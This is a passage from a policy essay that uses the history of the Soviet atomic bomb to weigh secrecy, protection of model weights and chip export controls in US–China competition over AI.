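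Knowing the method did not guarantee success either. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. For a fairer test of how much a description helps, the researchers gave the text of the paper to Fable 5, one of the original models, so that only the information it had changed. It still did not match the paper's result, so some of the difficulty must lie in implementing an idea even after someone else has explained it.

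The study covers one technique and a handful of models, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence about AI research in general. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar weaknesses in another small test. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and they responded to reviewers' criticism of their findings by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

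Epoch's experiment also did not measure how much an existence proof helps. To measure that, the researchers would have had to tell one group of models that a much better technique existed, without describing it, and tell another group nothing.

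## What the Soviet case does and does not imply for AI followers

No experiment has measured how much an existence proof helps an AI developer, so writers on AI policy have looked to history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some of these works draw on the 1940s, and writers have used the history of the first atomic bombs both to argue for strict secrecy and to warn against relying on it.

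### Opposite lessons about secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected American companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, before the end of the decade. He thought they were guarding their work on it no better than ordinary software. He wanted them to protect their model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical advances that make training work better. This would mean vetting and monitoring staff, cutting data centres off from the internet, and accepting government help.

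He argued for guarding the algorithms because he estimated that improvements to them cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly a factor of three, each year. Two years of advances would then be worth ten times as many chips, and four years a hundred times as many. He guessed that export controls had made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers, so a leak of one year's advances would cancel out their effect.

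These large figures depend on the leader being years ahead, as Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be. At his rate, six months of advances are worth a factor of only about 1.8, and by most measures the best Chinese models of 2026 were less than a year behind. He also named reinforcement learning among the breakthroughs that American laboratories might leak within two years. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in that time, but it had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm before OpenAI's model came out. Nobody has shown that it needed espionage.

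Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from Germany. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check his result against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb. The episode does show that withholding results can deprive a follower of a check on its own. But Germany never had an industrial programme to make fissile material, so a correct measurement might have given it a reactor but no bomb. Kurchatov knew that graphite worked and still needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb.

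Some people object that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that a country is better off working at 90 percent of its full speed and keeping its lead than having its rivals steal everything immediately.

The philosopher Toby Ord focused instead on the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. As Hatz recounts, he argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He concluded that developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it just before they build powerful AI. Aschenbrenner also wanted time for safety research, and thought a lead of one or two years would be enough but one or two months would not. The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone can keep such a lead.

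The Soviet case supports Ord on ideas and designs, since three people at Los Alamos separately gave away the design of the plutonium bomb. It supports Aschenbrenner somewhat more on practical skill, which Soviet intelligence found very hard to steal from the factories.

Secrecy also harms the side that imposes it. Hatz cites an argument by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. At KB-11, Lev Altshuler and his colleagues could not point out mistakes in papers they had never seen. Outside researchers who look for faults in AI models have the same problem if developers hide how the models were trained.

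### What a release gives away that an explosion did not

Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked, but nobody in Moscow could examine one. When a company releases an AI model, its rivals can use it the same day. They can compare its answers with those of their model, and train on its output.

A developer can avoid some of this by announcing a model without releasing it. In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview with the head of the chip designer Nvidia, Patel described how Anthropic held back its Mythos model for a month and let American companies use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Rivals then knew that such a model existed but could not query it, which is much closer to Stalin's position after Hiroshima.

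The table applies the five kinds of gain to AI.

| What the follower gains | From an AI release | From stolen weights | From stolen training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the goal is reachable | Yes, and users can test it | Yes | Yes, if the results come with them |
| Knowledge of which routes worked | Little, unless the developer explains | Some, from the model's structure | Yes |
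| Technical details | Few | The finished model, but not how to train it | Yes |
| A check on its own results | Yes, answer by answer | Yes | Yes, at each stage of training |
| A motive to hurry | Strong, if the release looks like a threat | Weak | Weak |

The Soviet case does not fit the theft of AI model weights well, because weights give the follower the product itself. Fuchs described a bomb, but Kurchatov still had to make the plutonium. *Situational Awareness* compares stealing weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, which is a fair comparison if the thief has enough chips to run the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once someone has released the weights.

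Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would do little for China without the recipe. He most feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research by itself, because it could then help build its own successor, which a stolen bomb could not have done. The models in Epoch AI's experiment were not good enough at inventing methods to fit his scenario, but leading laboratories already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones.

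Training methods are the closest counterpart in AI to what Fuchs supplied. A follower that steals them knows what to do but still has to find the chips, the data and the engineers. If models improve mainly because developers build larger data centres, a stolen method saves a follower little time, just as the bomb design saved little while KB-11 waited for plutonium. But if the next advance depends on an idea that only one laboratory has had, stealing it could save a great deal of time.

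A follower in AI can also hire people who know the methods, which Stalin could not do with the engineers who had built Hanford. Researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth trying. They could hardly write it down for a spy, but they take it with them to a new job. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the secrets.

These differences help explain why followers in AI need months where Stalin needed years. Gordin points out that no country has ever built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, even though every later one knew it could be done. Each country had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants first. When OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek already had a data centre and was close to finishing a strong base model, so it could start using what it had learned almost at once. An AI follower that had to build its chip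 industry first would be in a position much more like Kurchatov's.

Catching up also means less in AI than it did with the bomb. The Soviet Union became a nuclear power when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and it did not need to match each new American design to remain one. By the time an AI follower matches the leader's best model, the leader may have built a better one.

### Are chips like uranium?

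In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticized the American government's plan to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, Huang answered that a billion people had Nvidia's chips and that he recommended them to his family. When Patel suggested that chips were more like enriched uranium, Huang said, "it's a chip that they can make themselves."

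Both men have money at stake, since Huang wants to sell the chips and Amodei's company competes with the laboratories that would buy them. Patel's version of the analogy is better than Amodei's, because developers need chips to make a dangerous product, but the chips are not dangerous in themselves. But a chip can train one model after another, while uranium is used up, so a chip is more like a machine for enriching uranium.

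The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI has some basis. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that both need finite physical inputs that few countries can produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that officials can count both chips and nuclear material, and that a few suppliers dominate each. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime for chips, which governments could extend with a register of serial numbers and devices that report each chip's location.

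AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disagrees because AI has uses throughout the economy, smugglers have already moved many advanced chips to China, and other countries can learn to make them. It also argues that AI becomes more valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* makes the related point that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity.

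Chip controls have greater downsides because AI has many uses, but they may still slow a follower, even though others can eventually make chips. Others could eventually find uranium too, yet Groves's ore monopoly hampered the Soviet project for as long as the shortage lasted. The monopoly failed because Stalin's prospectors found large deposits in territory he controlled, so the question for chips is what would correspond to that search.

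Smuggled chips resemble the uranium oxide that Kikoin and Khariton found in a German tannery. They are ready to use and can get a project started, but the supply is limited. Chips made in China on older equipment are more like the low-grade uranium ore of Central Asia. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes how Huawei surprised analysts in August 2023 with a phone containing an advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made without ASML's best machines. Many of the chips from that production line were reportedly defective.

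AI has no real counterpart to the great uranium deposits of the Erzgebirge. The closest would be a Chinese version of ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. The podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese prototype. But the Soviets only had to find and mine the ore, while Chinese engineers have to develop such a machine and then make it work reliably in a factory. That is more like building a diffusion plant, which Soviet engineers finished too late for the first bomb. A monopoly on such machines could therefore last longer than Groves's monopoly on ore.

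A shortage of chips also does less harm than a shortage of uranium did. Kurchatov's production reactor could not have run on a small fraction of the uranium it needed, however ingenious the design, but a developer with too few chips can train a smaller model, train for longer or look for a more efficient method. The controls may delay and weaken its models, but they do not prevent it from building them.

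The practical effect of the shortage is disputed. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby debated it in 2026 with Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls in the Biden White House. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce at most about four percent as much AI computing power that year as Nvidia. He estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and expected it to be 17 times as good in two years. On those figures, Huawei would have to more than triple the number of chips it makes relative to Nvidia just to stay at four percent.

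Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and that China had enough cheap energy to make up for their lower quality by using more of them. He did not say how many were advanced AI chips. CEPA's *Compute* cites an American official who expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 of those in 2025, and reports that the company's 2026 target for its best model was 600,000. These numbers fit McGuire's account better than Huang's. Patel also asked how Nvidia could expect its much better chips to beat Huawei's if China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take the only choice they have, which does not explain why China would do just as well with worse chips.

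Mallaby's best evidence against the controls is that Chinese models were only three to six months behind despite them. McGuire answered that the gap would widen as training needed more chips, and that Chinese companies themselves complained of having too few. But he admitted that no law stopped them from training on computers rented from American cloud companies. The Soviet Union could not rent the American reactors at Hanford in the same way. Chips are also harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, because they do not give off radiation that a detector could pick up at a border.

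The later Cold War does not clearly show whether export controls slow a follower. Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that for practical purposes it worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) says the Soviet Union got around it with smuggling, spies and shipments through other countries, and did not fall behind for lack of key technologies. Both say the Soviet Union fell behind, but if the second is right, the controls contributed little to that.

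### Which measure matters depends on what the follower lacks

A government that wants to slow a follower should first ask what is holding it up.

If the follower doubts that the goal is possible, the leader gains most by hiding its success. Even imperfect secrecy may then be enough, since Stalin kept his project small before Hiroshima despite good reports from several spies. AI companies can seldom hide a success for long because they earn money by selling what they make. They can keep unreleased results secret, but then the public and most outside safety researchers do not learn of them either.

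If a follower has money and chips but does not know how to train a leading model, the most important ways to slow it are to guard research methods and publish less about them. These measures work only if the missing knowledge is what limits the follower's pace. Better protection of the bomb design might have delayed the Soviet project by anywhere from nothing to a couple of years.

Export controls matter most when the follower knows what to do but lacks the chips. They also give the follower a stronger reason to steal model weights, which makes protecting the weights more important. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a follower with stolen weights can skip the step that the controls make hardest. Groves did not face this problem, because the Soviet Union still needed uranium to build a bomb from stolen drawings.

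Chinese developers in 2026 seem to fit this last description. They do not doubt that powerful AI is possible, they publish strong research of their own, and they say they are short of chips. In their case, restricting chips and protecting model weights probably matter more than keeping algorithms secret, which Aschenbrenner considered more urgent in 2024. That ranking would change if one laboratory made an important discovery that others could not reproduce by studying its products.

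### When a restriction supplies the motive

A follower may also have everything it needs except a reason to hurry. After Hiroshima, France knew for nine years that a bomb was possible before its ministers seriously discussed building one, while Stalin, who felt threatened, acted within two weeks. With a follower like France, the leader's best policy is to avoid frightening it, which either a spectacular demonstration or boasting can do. The National Interest (2025) reports that the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had compared AI with the Manhattan Project. That comparison would probably not reassure a rival that remembered the project had ended with the atomic bombing of Japan.

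Restrictions can also frighten a follower or show it what to look for. In 1943 Groves let uranium compounds go to the Soviet Union because a refusal might have shown Moscow that uranium mattered. The American government took that risk in October 2022, when it restricted chip exports to China a month before ChatGPT made most people aware of what AI could do. McGuire said some officials were not yet certain that more computing power would keep producing better models, but anyone in Beijing who doubted it could see from the restrictions that Washington believed it.

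It is hard to say how much the export controls added to China's motive to make its own chips. Huawei already had a strong motive, because the Trump administration had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. AI Frontiers argues that export controls give the other side an incentive to develop substitutes. That is likely, but a company with that incentive still has to succeed in making the chips, and China might have tried even without the controls.

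Mallaby thinks the controls did a different kind of harm. In 2022, he argues, the United States could have asked China to help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, but it treated China as the threat. McGuire replied that there had been no chance of such a deal, because Chinese leaders saw arms control as a trick that had helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union.

The early atomic negotiations give both men some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international body. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This suggests that McGuire was right to expect a refusal in 2022, when the United States was well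 ahead. It also suggests that a rival will reject any agreement that keeps it behind, and the purpose of the controls was to keep China behind.

The technology writer Ben Thompson sees a more immediate danger. As TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarizes his view, China has a reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone while it depends on them, but it might prefer to put TSMC out of action if the United States cuts it off and then gains a decisive lead in AI. He would therefore let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best. Patel's argument against Huang also applies here, since even older chips would help China train better models. The Soviet case cannot settle which risk is greater, because Groves's uranium came mostly from the Belgian Congo, far out of Stalin's reach, while Taiwan is 70 miles from the Chinese coast.
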